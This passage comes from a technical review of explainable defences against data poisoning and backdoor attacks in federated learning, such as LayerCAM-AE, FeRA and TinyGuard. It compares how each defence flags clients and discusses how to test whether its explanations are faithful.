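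Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also report that honest clients with skewed data ended up with better models under RAB²-DEF than under DDaBA. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, their average accuracy was 88.0% under RAB²-DEF and 75.9% under DDaBA. The researchers scored each excluded client on its own model and every other client on the shared model. Exclusion doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. In the random-weights test, DDaBA excluded only about 6% of these clients in an average round. Even if the excluded clients had scored zero, the average would have been about 81%, but the reported figure is 71.7%. The final round may have had more exclusions than usual.

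### What the importance maps can explain

The preprint illustrates its explanations with maps for a single handwritten 0. The ordinary client's model relies on the outline of the digit. The map for an honest client with skewed data is less clear but still follows the outline. For the attackers, the important pixels are scattered over the image, although the map for the client with flipped labels highlights a few parts of the outline.

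A client could easily understand these pictures, and they are directly connected to its flag. The client's total is a sum over images and pixels, so the server can calculate exactly how much each one contributed. It can break down a Krum score in a similar way, but not SHERPA's clustering.

The server compares each client's map with the other clients' maps, but a person who sees only one map will probably compare it with the digit. If most clients' models had learned to recognise a disease from a label printed in the corner of the scan, a model that correctly relied on the diseased tissue would have the unusual map. To explain why it flagged that model, the server would have to show the model's map next to the other clients' maps and report the mean gap in the round.

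The importance map also inherits any errors in the linear model. The preprint cites REVEL, a framework for measuring the quality of local linear explanations, but doesn't report how well the linear models matched the clients' networks. If they matched poorly, the server could still explain its flag exactly in terms of the maps, but the maps wouldn't accurately describe what the client's model had learned.

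### Class activation maps

Class activation maps also highlight important parts of an image, using a convolutional network's internal calculations. The network passes small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern appears. One filter might respond to feathers and another to beaks. A class activation map combines the feature maps, usually from the last convolutional layer, to show which areas supported a particular class.

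The best-known version is Grad-CAM. It first calculates how strongly the class score $Y$ reacts to a small change at each position $p$ in feature map $A^m$. It averages these gradients over all $Z$ positions to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted feature maps:

$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^m_p}, \qquad M_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_m \alpha_m A^m_p\Big)$$

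The maximum replaces negative values with zero, so the heat map $M$ shows only evidence for the class. SHAP values can also show which pixels count against the class.

LayerCAM doesn't average the gradients. It gives every position its own weight and sets negative weights to zero before adding up the feature maps:

$$M_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_m \max\Big(0, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^m_p}\Big) A^m_p\Big)$$

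The difference matters when a feature supports the class in one place and counts against it in another. For example, a single feature map might have values of 3 and 1 at two positions, with gradients of 0.6 and −0.8. The average gradient is −0.1, so Grad-CAM computes −0.3 and −0.1, replaces both with zero and produces a blank map. LayerCAM gives 1.8 at the first position and 0 at the second.

### From heat map to reconstruction error

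*A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents LayerCAM-AE, a defence that combines LayerCAM with an autoencoder. In each round, the server picks one image at random from its test data, runs it through every client's model and computes a heat map for each model. It then trains an autoencoder on all the maps. Since most clients are honest, the autoencoder should rebuild their maps well and the attackers' maps badly.

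The anomaly score $R_i$ is the average absolute difference between a client's heat map and the rebuilt version. The server flags the client if

$$R_i > \bar R + k\,\sigma_R$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in the round, and an engineer sets $k$. The server also holds a vote every third round and removes clients that it has flagged at least twice in the last three. In the other rounds, it simply drops whichever clients it flags.

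The published voting formula is reversed, because it keeps a client if it seemed honest in fewer than two rounds. The accompanying description is correct, and the software must have followed it, since the reported detection is perfect.

In the tests, 21 honest clients and three attackers trained for 100 rounds on either images of house numbers or CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. The attackers intercepted the honest clients' updates and used them to design an update that would damage the shared model while staying within a chosen distance of it. LayerCAM-AE found every attacker and flagged no honest clients in all eight combinations of dataset, network and data distribution. The table compares the defences for one combination, a network called RegNetY trained on unevenly divided CIFAR-100 data.

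| Defence | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| FAA-DL (a support vector machine) | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| Grad-CAM with an autoencoder | 82.8% | 2.0% |
| LayerCAM with Krum | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| LayerCAM-AE | 100% | 0% |

Multi-Krum was more likely to flag an honest client than an attacker, but the attack was designed to defeat defences that measure distance. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attacker that also tried to keep its heat map normal. An attacker that knew about the heat-map defence might add that goal to its training objective, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did to evade a cosine check.

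With the same network and very uneven CIFAR-100 data, the three attackers had an average reconstruction error of 0.214, while the honest clients' averages were 0.006 or 0.007. If $k$ is 1.5, these values give a cut-off of about 0.14, well below the attackers' errors. As in ZTA-FL, more attackers would weaken the detector. If 12 of the 24 clients were attackers with the same errors, the cut-off would rise to 0.27 and the server would flag no clients.

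Zheng and colleagues tested 12 attackers, and the shared model's accuracy stayed within 8.1 points of its accuracy with three. The server could have flagged all 12 only if $k$ was at most 1, but they describe $k$ simply as an empirical setting. An engineer who doesn't know how many attackers to expect would find $k$ harder to choose, and a lower value would cause more clients to be flagged in a round where everyone is honest.

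### GradCAM-AE and ViCAM-DFL

*GradCAM-AE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that uses Grad-CAM. This version had already appeared as a baseline in the LayerCAM-AE tests, so its later publication doesn't make it the more advanced design. The paper tests it with 18 honest clients and two attackers on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. When clients had similar data, it classified every client correctly. With uneven CIFAR-10 data and a ResNet-18 network, it found every attacker but also flagged an average of about 1.6% of honest clients per round.

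Smaller changes were harder to detect. The server found 95.5% of attackers when they altered 20% of the model's parameters and all of them when they altered half. It also found 98.5% of attackers when they enlarged their updates and 100% when they changed the updates' direction.

The shared model's accuracy fell as the data became more uneven, from 86% in the least uneven setting to 83% in the middle one and 60% in the most uneven. Zheng and colleagues attribute the 60% result to poor detection. (They define the parameter for unevenness inconsistently, so this order assumes its usual definition.) They also expect the defence to detect backdoors, because a malicious client's heat map should look different, but they left that test for future work. Bhagoji and colleagues' nearly identical visual explanations are a reason to doubt that it would work.

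The LayerCAM-AE experiments suggest one reason uneven data is difficult. In the sixth round of a test on very uneven CIFAR-100 data, Grad-CAM produced no heat map for four honest clients, and the server mistook them for attackers. LayerCAM produced maps for all four, so the explanation method had caused the flags. It would have been false to report that the clients' models had ignored the image.

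LayerCAM makes blank maps less likely but doesn't always prevent them. If a hospital has no cases of a disease, training may lower its model's output for that disease on almost any image. If the server then requests a heat map for that disease, the gradients could be negative everywhere, and both methods would produce a blank map. Whether the blank map leads to a flag would depend partly on which image the server chose.

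*ViCAM-DFL*, by Zheng, Gao and colleagues, applies the LayerCAM formula to federations without a server, where clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. Each client computes heat maps for its neighbours' models on one of its own test images, trains an autoencoder on them, and leaves out any model whose reconstruction error is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The client therefore decides whether to use a neighbour's model in that round from a single image, without a vote. Different clients could reach different decisions about the same neighbour, because each uses its own image and compares a different group of models.

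The article reports perfect detection for a client with 24 neighbours, three of them malicious. But its results table contains the same 72 figures, including those for every baseline, as the LayerCAM-AE article reports for the same dataset and networks. It therefore adds no independent evidence that the defence works. Zheng and colleagues also assume that honest participants use the same datasets for training and detection, which would not be true of hospitals with different patients.

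### The map and the autoencoder's decision

Zheng and colleagues describe heat maps as a way to make updates visually interpretable. In all three systems, however, a person sees the heat map while the autoencoder's error determines the flag. The two can point to different parts of the image. Here is a heat map divided into four areas:

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
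| Client's heat map | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rebuilt heat map | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The average difference is 0.2, close to the attackers' errors in the LayerCAM-AE tests. The whole score comes from the second and third areas, which are dark in the client's map. The autoencoder made them brighter, perhaps because they were bright in most other clients' maps. It rebuilt the bright first area perfectly, so that area adds nothing to the score, but a reviewer would look there and might conclude that the client's model had relied on the wrong object.

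The server could correct this misunderstanding by also showing the rebuilt map and the differences. These would show exactly how each area contributed to the score, but not why the autoencoder produced brighter values there. That depends on the other maps it was trained on. If several more clients had sent models with similar maps, the autoencoder might have rebuilt this one accurately. RAB²-DEF avoids this problem because it compares the maps directly.

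An unusual heat map doesn't show what is wrong with a client's data or model. The map may also describe the model inaccurately, and researchers check for this separately with randomisation tests.

### Comparing heat maps one class at a time

An autoencoder reduces a client's heat map to a single reconstruction error. *Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Using Explainable AI* (2025) keeps more detail by comparing Grad-CAM maps separately for each class. It groups the maps with DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN that uses one fixed distance to decide which points are neighbours. The method looks for clients whose maps for particular classes differ from those of other clients, which may mean they flipped those labels.

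In the earlier example, three of ten clients swapped the labels 1 and 7. Their models classify a handwritten 1 as a 7, so their class 1 heat maps for that image are likely to be weak or oddly placed. The other seven clients' maps should highlight the stroke. DBSCAN could then separate the two groups in classes 1 and 7, while keeping all ten clients' maps in one cluster for each of the other eight classes.

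Comparing maps one class at a time avoids the problem this swap causes for SHERPA's published rule, because honest clients' maps for class 1 never share a cluster with attackers' maps for class 7.

Comparing heat maps for each class could also give a client a more useful reason for its flag: "Your model's heat maps differ from most others for classes 1 and 7, but not for the other digits." The client could then check those labels first. An autoencoder's error on one randomly chosen image doesn't identify the affected classes, and an image of a 4 might not reveal that the labels for 1 and 7 were swapped.

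The 2025 work reports accurate detection on MNIST and FashionMNIST, even when a substantial share of clients is malicious. However, clusters alone don't show which group has the wrong labels. Trusting the larger group fails once most clients have swapped labels, as it would in SHERPA. A specialist hospital could also have unusual maps for just one class, the rare disease it treats, and would look much like a client that had mislabelled that disease.

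## Detectors built from named measurements

Some detectors compute a few named quantities, such as the length of an update, and compare them with cut-offs. The server can then explain a flag exactly by giving the rule and the client's numbers, because the detector used nothing else. Heat maps and reconstruction errors, by contrast, need interpretation before they can explain a flag.

### Robust scores

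Suppose five clients send updates with lengths (norms) of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0. The median is 1.0. The distances from it are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 3.0, and the median of those distances, 0.1, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). A robust score divides each client's difference from the median by the MAD:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \operatorname{median}(x)}{\operatorname{MAD}(x)}$$

The last client scores (4.0 − 1.0)/0.1, or 30. If the server used the mean and standard deviation instead, the client would score only 2.0, because the length of its own update raises the mean to 1.6 and the standard deviation to 1.2. In a group of five, no value can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the rule in ZTA-FL could never flag any client. The median and MAD are much harder for a minority of attackers to move.

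Now suppose the last client is an honest hospital whose update has a length of 1.5. The median and MAD stay the same, and the hospital scores 5. With a cut-off of 3, the server flags the update and can tell the hospital that its length was five MADs above the median. But the server would give the same explanation to any client with that score, whether it had unusual patients, trained for longer than the others, or enlarged its update on purpose.

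The score also depends on how similar the other clients' updates are in length. If their lengths were 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00, the MAD would be 0.01, and a client with an update of length 1.05 would also score 5. That update would be only 5% longer than the median, so the server should report the lengths as well as the score.

The cut-off determines how often honest clients get flagged. If their values followed a normal distribution, a cut-off of 2.5 would flag about 4.6% of these clients because their values are too high, and a cut-off of 6 would flag almost none. Uneven data can produce more extreme values, so the real rates may be higher.

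### TinyGuard: a robust score for many statistics

*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) summarises each client's update as a list of statistics called a fingerprint. The fingerprint contains three measures of the update's length, each layer's share of that length, and the mean, variance and skewness of the entries. It also includes the proportion of entries close to zero and the share of the total magnitude that comes from the largest entries. The server measures the distance between each client's fingerprint and the list of medians across clients, then converts these distances into robust scores. It excludes clients that score above a cut-off, typically between 2 and 3.

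As with a Krum score, the server can split the squared distance into exact contributions, one per statistic, but the published formula doesn't put the statistics on a common scale. One of the length measures adds up the absolute values of all the entries. For an update with a million entries of size 0.001, this measure is 1,000, and a 1% difference in it adds 100 to the squared distance. A layer's share of the length can differ by at most 1, so it adds at most 1 to the squared distance. Using the exact contributions, the server would therefore attribute most flags to this length measure, even when the strangest thing about an update was a change in one layer.

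The fingerprint also contains little information about direction. If a client reverses the sign of every entry in its update, only the mean and skewness change. When both are close to zero in an honest update, reversing it barely changes the fingerprint, even though the reversed update pushes the model the wrong way.

This is a problem for the claim by Mahdavi and colleagues that an attacker can't match an honest fingerprint and still poison the model effectively. Their evidence is an attack that tried to do both. When they gave more priority to a normal fingerprint, the attack's cosine similarity to the poisoning direction fell from 0.33 to 0.07. That result doesn't rule out a different attack that does both.

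They also report a detection precision of about 0.80 when 20% of clients are hostile and reverse the signs of their updates. The figure hardly changed when they raised the cut-off from 2.5 to 10. A detector that never flagged anyone would also classify 80% of these clients correctly, so the figure is weak evidence that the flags were accurate.

### FeRA: flags for too much consistency

Most detectors flag clients for being unusual. In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) present FeRA, which can also flag a client for being too consistent. They argue that a backdoor has to keep working for many rounds while the shared model changes, so an attacker's model must respond consistently. FeRA stands for Federated Representative-Attention, but they use "attention" to mean weighted measures of variance, not a trained mechanism like Wan and Chen's.

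The server runs 64 reference samples through each client's model and through the current shared model. For every sample, it records the numbers that enter the final classification layer, then subtracts the shared model's numbers from the client's. The differences show how the client's training changed the model's response. From these differences and the models' parameters, the server computes six measurements:

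| Measurement | What it measures | What counts against a client |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral attention | Variance of the changes across samples, in the direction where they vary most | Used in the combined score and spectral ratio |
| Spatial attention | Total size of the changes | Used in the combined score |
| Combined score | The first two after rescaling, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | A low value |
| Directional attention | Cosine similarity between the client's parameters and the shared model's | A low value |
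| Mutual similarity | Highest cosine similarity to any other client's parameters | A high value |
| Spectral ratio | Spectral attention divided by the round's median | A very high value |

For example, an honest client's training might change one of the recorded numbers by +0.8 for one reference image and −0.6 for another, while an attacker's changes it by +0.1 for both. Based on these changes alone, the honest client has a spectral attention of 0.98 and a spatial attention of 1.0. The attacker's spectral attention is 0 because its two changes are identical, and its spatial attention is only 0.14 because they are small.

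The measurements feed two filters. The consistency filter flags a client if it is in the lower half of the round for both the combined score and directional attention, and its mutual similarity is above a cut-off. This cut-off is the 60th percentile in the main text but the 70th in an appendix. The norm-inflation filter flags a client whose spectral ratio is more than six MADs above the median. If either filter flags a client, the server reduces its weight to a tenth instead of excluding it.

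A specialist hospital's training changes the model's responses a lot, so the hospital will probably pass the consistency filter but could fail the norm-inflation filter. The consistency filter is riskier for ordinary clients. Two hospitals with similar patients may train similar models, and if the shared model already handles those patients well, neither hospital will change it much.

Half of the clients are always in the lower half of a ranking, even when everyone is honest. If the three rankings were unrelated, about 10% of honest clients would meet all three conditions by chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). In tests with the default cut-offs from the appendix, the server flagged a higher share of honest clients, 16% to 36%, and 37% to 53% of the flagged clients were honest. Obioma and colleagues let flagged clients keep a tenth of their weight partly to limit the harm from such mistakes.

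### What FeRA's names leave out

The rule is readable, but some of the names are misleading. To compute "directional attention", the server compares whole models, although the name suggests that it checks which way an update points. Whole models are always similar because every client starts from the shared model. Suppose the shared model has the parameters (20, 0), and two clients send back (20, 1) and (20, −1). Their updates point in opposite directions, yet both clients' models have a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the shared model. It would therefore be wrong to tell a client with low directional attention that its update went against the others.

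"Norm inflation" has a similar problem. The formula measures how much a client's changes vary across the reference samples, not how long its update is, so a hospital could fail this filter with an update of ordinary length. To explain a flag faithfully, the server should say which filter the client failed and what it measured.

The two filters catch different attacks. One attack, Anticipate, adds variation to avoid looking too consistent. Its backdoor worked on 95.5% of triggered images with the consistency filter alone, about as often as with no defence, and on 1.8% with both filters.

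Obioma and colleagues report an average backdoor accuracy of 1.67% as their main result, compared with 91.7% without a defence. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered images on which the backdoor worked. The averages cover one attack, Neurotoxin, on CIFAR-10 photographs at three levels of uneven data. Ten of the 100 clients were hostile, and the server picked ten clients per round.

FeRA did less well in harder tests. Across eight other attacks and five data distributions, the average attack success rate was 3.09%. It rose to 7.63% when the data were most uneven, where one attack succeeded 18.7% of the time. An attacker that knew what FeRA measures and tried to keep those measurements normal reached a 10.9% success rate on CIFAR-10.

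The results also depend on the reference data and on which layers the server examines. Against Neurotoxin, halving the reference set to 32 samples raised backdoor accuracy from 1.35% to 3.63%. Using 64 images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, had a similar effect. When the server combined the usual layer with two earlier ones, the defence failed, with a backdoor accuracy of 92.8%.

### Comparing how models group samples

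*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) also compares each client's model with the shared model on reference samples, but it treats a client as atypical if its training changed the model too much. This detector would classify a client that barely changes the model as normal, whereas FeRA could flag it as suspicious.

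In many networks, each unit is either on or off for a given input. The method uses this to calculate, on the server, an affinity for every pair of samples, which is the share of a layer's units that are in the same state for both. Suppose a layer of the shared model has four units. For one image they are on, on, off, off, and for another they are on, on, off, on. Three of the four match, so the affinity is 0.75. After a client's training, the second image might give off, off, on, on while the first image's pattern stays the same. The affinity is then 0, so this layer no longer treats the two images as similar.

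The server combines the changes in affinity over all 128 samples and all layers into a single divergence, then converts it to a robust score. The order of the units does not affect the divergence, so the two networks with swapped units in the SHERPA example would have a divergence of 0, even though the cosine similarity of their parameters was 0.

This measurement could produce unusually concrete explanations. The server could find the pairs of samples whose affinity changed most and report to a hospital that the shared model represents two scans as similar while the hospital's model separates them. A doctor could then look at the scans and judge whether the distinction makes medical sense.

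The server would have more trouble identifying the responsible layer. The formula gives later layers less weight when the first layer has changed, on the assumption that early differences are more fundamental. With 128 samples, a typical change in affinity of 0.05 makes the first layer's divergence about 6.4. The formula then scales the second layer's divergence to less than 0.2% of its value, so an explanation would nearly always point to the first layer.

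Pérez-Corral and colleagues tested the score with ten clients, one of which had noisy, rotated or blurred images. That client consistently scored much higher than the others on both clothing images and CIFAR-10. They did not test any attackers. When they made the data very uneven across clients without corrupting any images, some clients also deviated persistently from the rest. A high score could therefore come from a faulty scanner or a specialist hospital, and a doctor might need those pairs of scans to tell which.

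### A learned policy on top of readable signals

The detectors so far apply fixed rules to their measurements. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) instead uses a neural network to determine how to act on them. The server computes three signals for each client: how closely its model aligns with the shared model, how far the model's length is from the median, and how the model affects accuracy on validation data.

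The server uses these signals to update its belief that the client is honest. Suppose that belief starts at 90%, and the next round's signals are three times as likely if the client is an attacker as if it is honest. The odds of honesty fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the belief falls to 75%. A second round with the same ratio lowers it to 50%. The calculation is simple enough that the server could show a client exactly how each round changed the belief.

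A deep Q-network then chooses whether to raise, lower or hold the client's trust score, which sets the client's weight in the average. The network is trained by trial and error to estimate the future reward from each action. With ten clients, its input is 40 numbers (three signals and one belief per client), which pass through two layers of 64 units.

At this point the rule is no longer readable. Suppose a client's update was twice as long as the median and lowered validation accuracy by three points, and the network reduced its trust in the client. The client would probably accept those two measurements as the reason, even though the decision may have depended mostly on the client's earlier record or another client's signals, which the network also received. The explanation "Lowering your trust had the highest expected reward" is faithful, but the client can't learn from it what was wrong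 with its update.

Palit also ran the system with fewer signals. Without the validation signal, the backdoor's success rate rose from 42.8% to 45.4%, and with alignment alone it was 47.0%. These results suggest that the signals help a little in general, but they can't show which signal caused a particular reduction in trust.

The decisions were also not very accurate, with a ROC-AUC of only 0.55 when the system used all three signals. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest client, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Explaining the network's decision about a client would have limited value when its decisions barely separated attackers from honest clients. In the baseline test, the backdoor worked on about 1% of triggered images after the first round and 43% after the fiftieth.

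Like Wan and Chen's detector, the network needs staged attacks for training, because its reward depends on whether it penalised the right clients and how often the backdoor worked.

### One error value per client

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez reduce what the server receives to one number per client. Their system, FL-EAS, has 21 clients that monitor different parts of a simulated water network, such as tanks and pumps. Each client trains an autoencoder on its normal sensor readings and sends the server the average reconstruction error instead of the model's parameters. The server puts the 21 errors into a list, which a classifier uses to determine whether the network is under attack.

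An FL-EAS alarm concerns the physical system, not the honesty of a client. Like FeRA, FL-EAS can treat excessive regularity as a warning sign. Attackers sometimes hide their actions by replacing sensor readings with simple false ones, which an autoencoder can rebuild almost perfectly. In one attack, a pump's readings formed a flat line, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error was only 0.00005. An explanation such as "Pump 1's readings were too regular to be real" could easily be understood by an operator.

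In tests on hidden attacks, FL-EAS had a recall of 99.9% and a precision of 90.8%. Pinto and colleagues also claim that sending so little information protects the system against poisoning, but they don't report a test with hostile clients, which could send false errors.

The 21 errors are easier to interpret than the classifier that uses them. The classifier is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and the effect of one client's error on a tree's output can depend on the other errors. Pinto and colleagues therefore use SHAP to explain individual alarms. In the attack on Pump 1, low errors from three pumps and one tank moved the classifier's output towards an alarm, while the error from Tank 2 moved it slightly away.

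They also rank the clients by their overall importance to the classifier, and present this as a way to trace an alarm to its source. Tank 2 and Pump 1 rank highest. But the ranking is the same for every alarm, so an operator who relied on it during the attack on Pump 1 might have inspected Tank 2, whose readings had counted against the alarm.

A fixed rule, such as raising an alarm whenever a client's error falls below 0.0001, would need no SHAP values to explain it. But it would miss any attack that shows up only in a combination of errors, and Pinto and colleagues chose XGBoost to find such combinations.

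## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Attention weights, SHAP values and heat maps summarise complicated calculations, and the summaries can be wrong. Looking at an explanation is a poor way to detect these errors. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) point out in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that visual inspection can favour whichever methods people find compelling.

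Four kinds of test give better evidence. In each, the server changes something and checks whether the flag or explanation responds as it should.

### Removing the cited part

If an explanation says that one part of an update caused a flag, the server can replace that part with ordinary values and compute the score again. Suppose a detector flags any client whose score exceeds 10, and the four layers of a client's update contribute 7, 3, 1 and 1, which makes 12. Resetting a layer removes its contribution:

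| Layers reset | New score | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Yes |
| First | 5 | No |
| Second | 9 | No |
| Third | 11 | Yes |
| Fourth | 11 | Yes |
| Third and fourth | 10 | No |

The server could truthfully tell the client that it would not have flagged the update without the first layer's contribution. The same is true of the second layer, so neither layer alone is "the reason" for the flag. A complete explanation is that the flag required both layers and at least one other.

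The sizes of the contributions don't show this. The first layer adds more than twice as much to the score as the second, but the flag depends on both equally. If we compute Shapley values for the flag instead of the score, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, the first two layers get 5/12 each and the other two get 1/12 each.

In many detectors, the cut-off depends on the whole round, so the server has to recompute that as well. RAB²-DEF, for instance, excludes clients whose gap is at least 3.03 times the mean gap. Suppose nine clients have gaps of 0.10 and a tenth has a gap of 0.45. The mean is 0.135 and the cut-off is 0.409, so the server excludes the tenth client. Now suppose removing the highlighted pixels lowers that client's gap to 0.40 and leaves the other gaps unchanged. The mean falls to 0.130 and the cut-off to 0.394, so the server still excludes the client, even though 0.40 is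 below the original cut-off. The highlighted pixels were therefore not necessary for the flag.

A common criticism of removal tests is that the altered input may be unlike anything the system normally receives. For example, no client would send an update with one layer from the median client and the rest from a specialist hospital. An autoencoder might rebuild this update badly, which could raise the score even though the server removed the part that had caused the flag. Setting the layer's changes to zero isn't neutral either, because a detector such as FeRA can count very small changes against a client. The server's operator should therefore try several replacements and be wary of a result that depends on which one is used.

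Researchers also use removal to test explanations of a model's predictions. They delete inputs a few at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and record the model's confidence in the original class after each step. The deletion score is the average confidence, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, they add inputs instead, again starting with the highest-ranked, and a higher score is better.

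*Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* reports deletion and insertion scores for the xFedAlign system. Each client trains a small model to imitate the main one, uses it to rank the most important inputs for each class, and sends the server a shortened list. On handwritten digits with uneven client data, xFedAlign had a deletion score of 0.170 and an insertion score of 0.843, compared with 0.337 and 0.737 when clients computed explanations separately.

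The same experiments show a weakness of deletion scores. The best score, 0.126, belonged to a deliberately simple model that classified only 44.9% of digits correctly, compared with 93.0% for xFedAlign. A model that is unsure from the start has a low average confidence even if its explanation ranks the pixels badly. For example, an unsure model whose confidence goes from 0.20 to 0.18, 0.15 and 0.10 has an average of 0.16, while a confident model with an excellent explanation might go from 0.95 to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, for an average of 0.36. The simple model's insertion score, 0.425, was a better indication of the problem.

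xFedAlign nudges each client's explanations towards those of the other clients without changing the main model, which could make the explanations less faithful. The researchers checked this with a removal test. When they increased the strength of the nudge from 0 to 0.4, their measure of disagreement between clients fell from 0.0925 to 0.0793, while the deletion score stayed at about 0.17. The nudge therefore did little harm to faithfulness on average, although an average over eight clients could hide a change for one specialist client.

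### Randomising the model

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained parameters with random ones and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on random labels. Grad-CAM's maps responded to these changes, but some other methods produced nearly the same map even with much of the network randomised, because their maps mostly traced the edges in the image.

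For flagged updates, the server should randomise the model being explained. This is the client's model if a heat map describes what that model has learned, or the detector if attention weights or SHAP values explain a trained detector. The test doesn't apply to a rule such as Krum, which has no trained parameters.

Some attack experiments come close to randomisation tests of client models. RAB²-DEF decides which clients to exclude by comparing their importance maps. On CIFAR-10, it excluded nearly every client that submitted random weights, so the random weights must have changed the maps. In the SHERPA tests, the attackers trained on random labels, and their SHAP values looked much the same across the ten digits. Both results show that the explanations depend on the client's model when it is almost completely broken, but not that they would respond to a small, targeted change.

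Passing a randomisation test is also weak evidence that an explanation fits a particular flag. Wan and Chen's ranking of layers would pass, because randomising their detector's key encoder would change it, yet the ranking is the same for every client.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They found that uninformative maps can score well. Random noise does, because a new sample never resembles the last one. They also found that a faithful map may change only partly if the test randomises just the later layers, because strong activations in the earlier layers remain and are still likely to have a large effect on the output. LayerCAM, for example, multiplies activations by gradients, so an area with very strong activations may stay bright even when the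 gradients come from random layers. It is therefore unclear how much a map has to change to pass.

### Repeating with other reference data

SHAP values and heat maps depend on the samples the server uses. To test how much, the server can repeat the calculation with other samples and record the flag and the explanation each time. Suppose it tries 20 sets of reference images and flags a client with 19 of them. In 11 of those cases, the client's attributions differ most from other clients' for class 7, and in the other eight, for class 4. Since the explanation changes with the samples even though the flag rarely does, the server shouldn't tell the client that its problem is class 7.

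Such differences could arise in ZTA-FL, which uses ten regional servers. Each server computes SHAP values with a background of 100 random samples from its own validation data, so two identical clients could get different stability scores if they reported to different servers. Singh and colleagues suggest cutting the background to 20 samples in large federations. Doing so made the calculation five times faster and reduced accuracy by less than 3%, but they don't report whether it changed which clients the server flagged or which features had the largest SHAP values.

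The choice of samples is also a security problem. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks that alter only the data used to compute the explanation, not the model. In one, the attacker picks a biased sample that still resembles the full dataset, so checking the sample's overall distribution may not reveal the manipulation. A hostile client can't do this if the server chooses its own reference data, but may be able to if the server collects reference samples from clients.

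A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A server that told every client "Your last layer was unusual" would give a perfectly stable explanation. An explanation should vary if the detector's decision depends on the reference sample, as it does in SHERPA. The server should compare the change in the explanation with the change in the calculation behind the flag. If the score and its components barely change while the stated reason changes completely, the explanation method is probably at fault.

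### Planting a known attack

In the other three tests, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. The server can instead create a case where the correct explanation is known. It takes an update that the detector accepts, alters a single layer until the detector flags the update, and checks whether the explanation identifies that layer. Because everything else is identical, the altered layer must be responsible for the change from accepted to flagged.

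Suppose the server runs 20 tests, each with an attack planted in one layer of a ten-layer network, and the explanation identifies the right layer in 14 of them, or 70%. Random guesses would be right 10% of the time. The server has to vary the layer it plants the attack in, since an explanation that always named the last layer would get a perfect result if every attack were there.

The server can instead plant a problem in the data, for example by swapping the labels 1 and 7 before training a simulated client. This is more realistic, but the correct explanation is less certain because training on swapped labels changes many layers and may also make the update longer. If the detector reacted to the length, an explanation that named the length would be faithful even though it didn't mention labels. Checking whether an explanation mentions the labels therefore measures whether it helps people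 find the cause, which is useful but different from faithfulness.

A server could also plant harmless causes, since tests that contain only attacks can't show whether an explanation distinguishes the two. For example, it could simulate a hospital with many cases of a rare disease, wait for the detector to flag it, and compare the explanation with the one for flipped labels. If the explanations are similar, a reviewer couldn't use them to tell the hospital from a client with flipped labels.

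Planted attacks are usually easier to explain than real ones, because the tester chooses a clear location and doesn't try to deceive the explanation method. High accuracy on planted attacks is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy a server should expect when a client is hostile.

### Which tests the defences report

The table lists the reported experiments that come closest to the four tests.

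| Defence | What the researchers changed | Closest test | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTA-FL | Number of SHAP background samples | Other reference data | Accuracy |
| SHERPA | Number of reference samples | Other reference data | Correct and wrong flags |
| SHERPA | Clients' labels, made random | Randomisation | Flags, clusters and example heat maps |
| RAB²-DEF | Clients' weights, made random | Randomisation | Exclusions and example maps |
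| GradCAM-AE | Share of parameters the attacker altered | Planted attack | Attackers flagged |
| FeRA | Size and source of reference data | Other reference data | Backdoor accuracy |
| FeRA | Which filters were active | Removal | Backdoor accuracy |
| Palit's deep Q-network | Which signals the system received | Removal | Backdoor success |
| FL-EAS | Location of a simulated attack | Planted attack | Alarms, with SHAP values for individual cases |

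Most of these experiments measure whether the defence still works after the change, not whether its explanations are faithful. FL-EAS comes closest to testing an explanation against a planted attack, because its designers knew which pump the simulated attack had targeted and could compare that with the SHAP values. However, one or two examples can't establish a success rate.

Singh and colleagues report none of the four tests for ZTA-FL's explanations. The removal tests for xFedAlign are more thorough than any in the table, but xFedAlign explains predictions and doesn't flag clients.

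### Clients that keep their attributions stable

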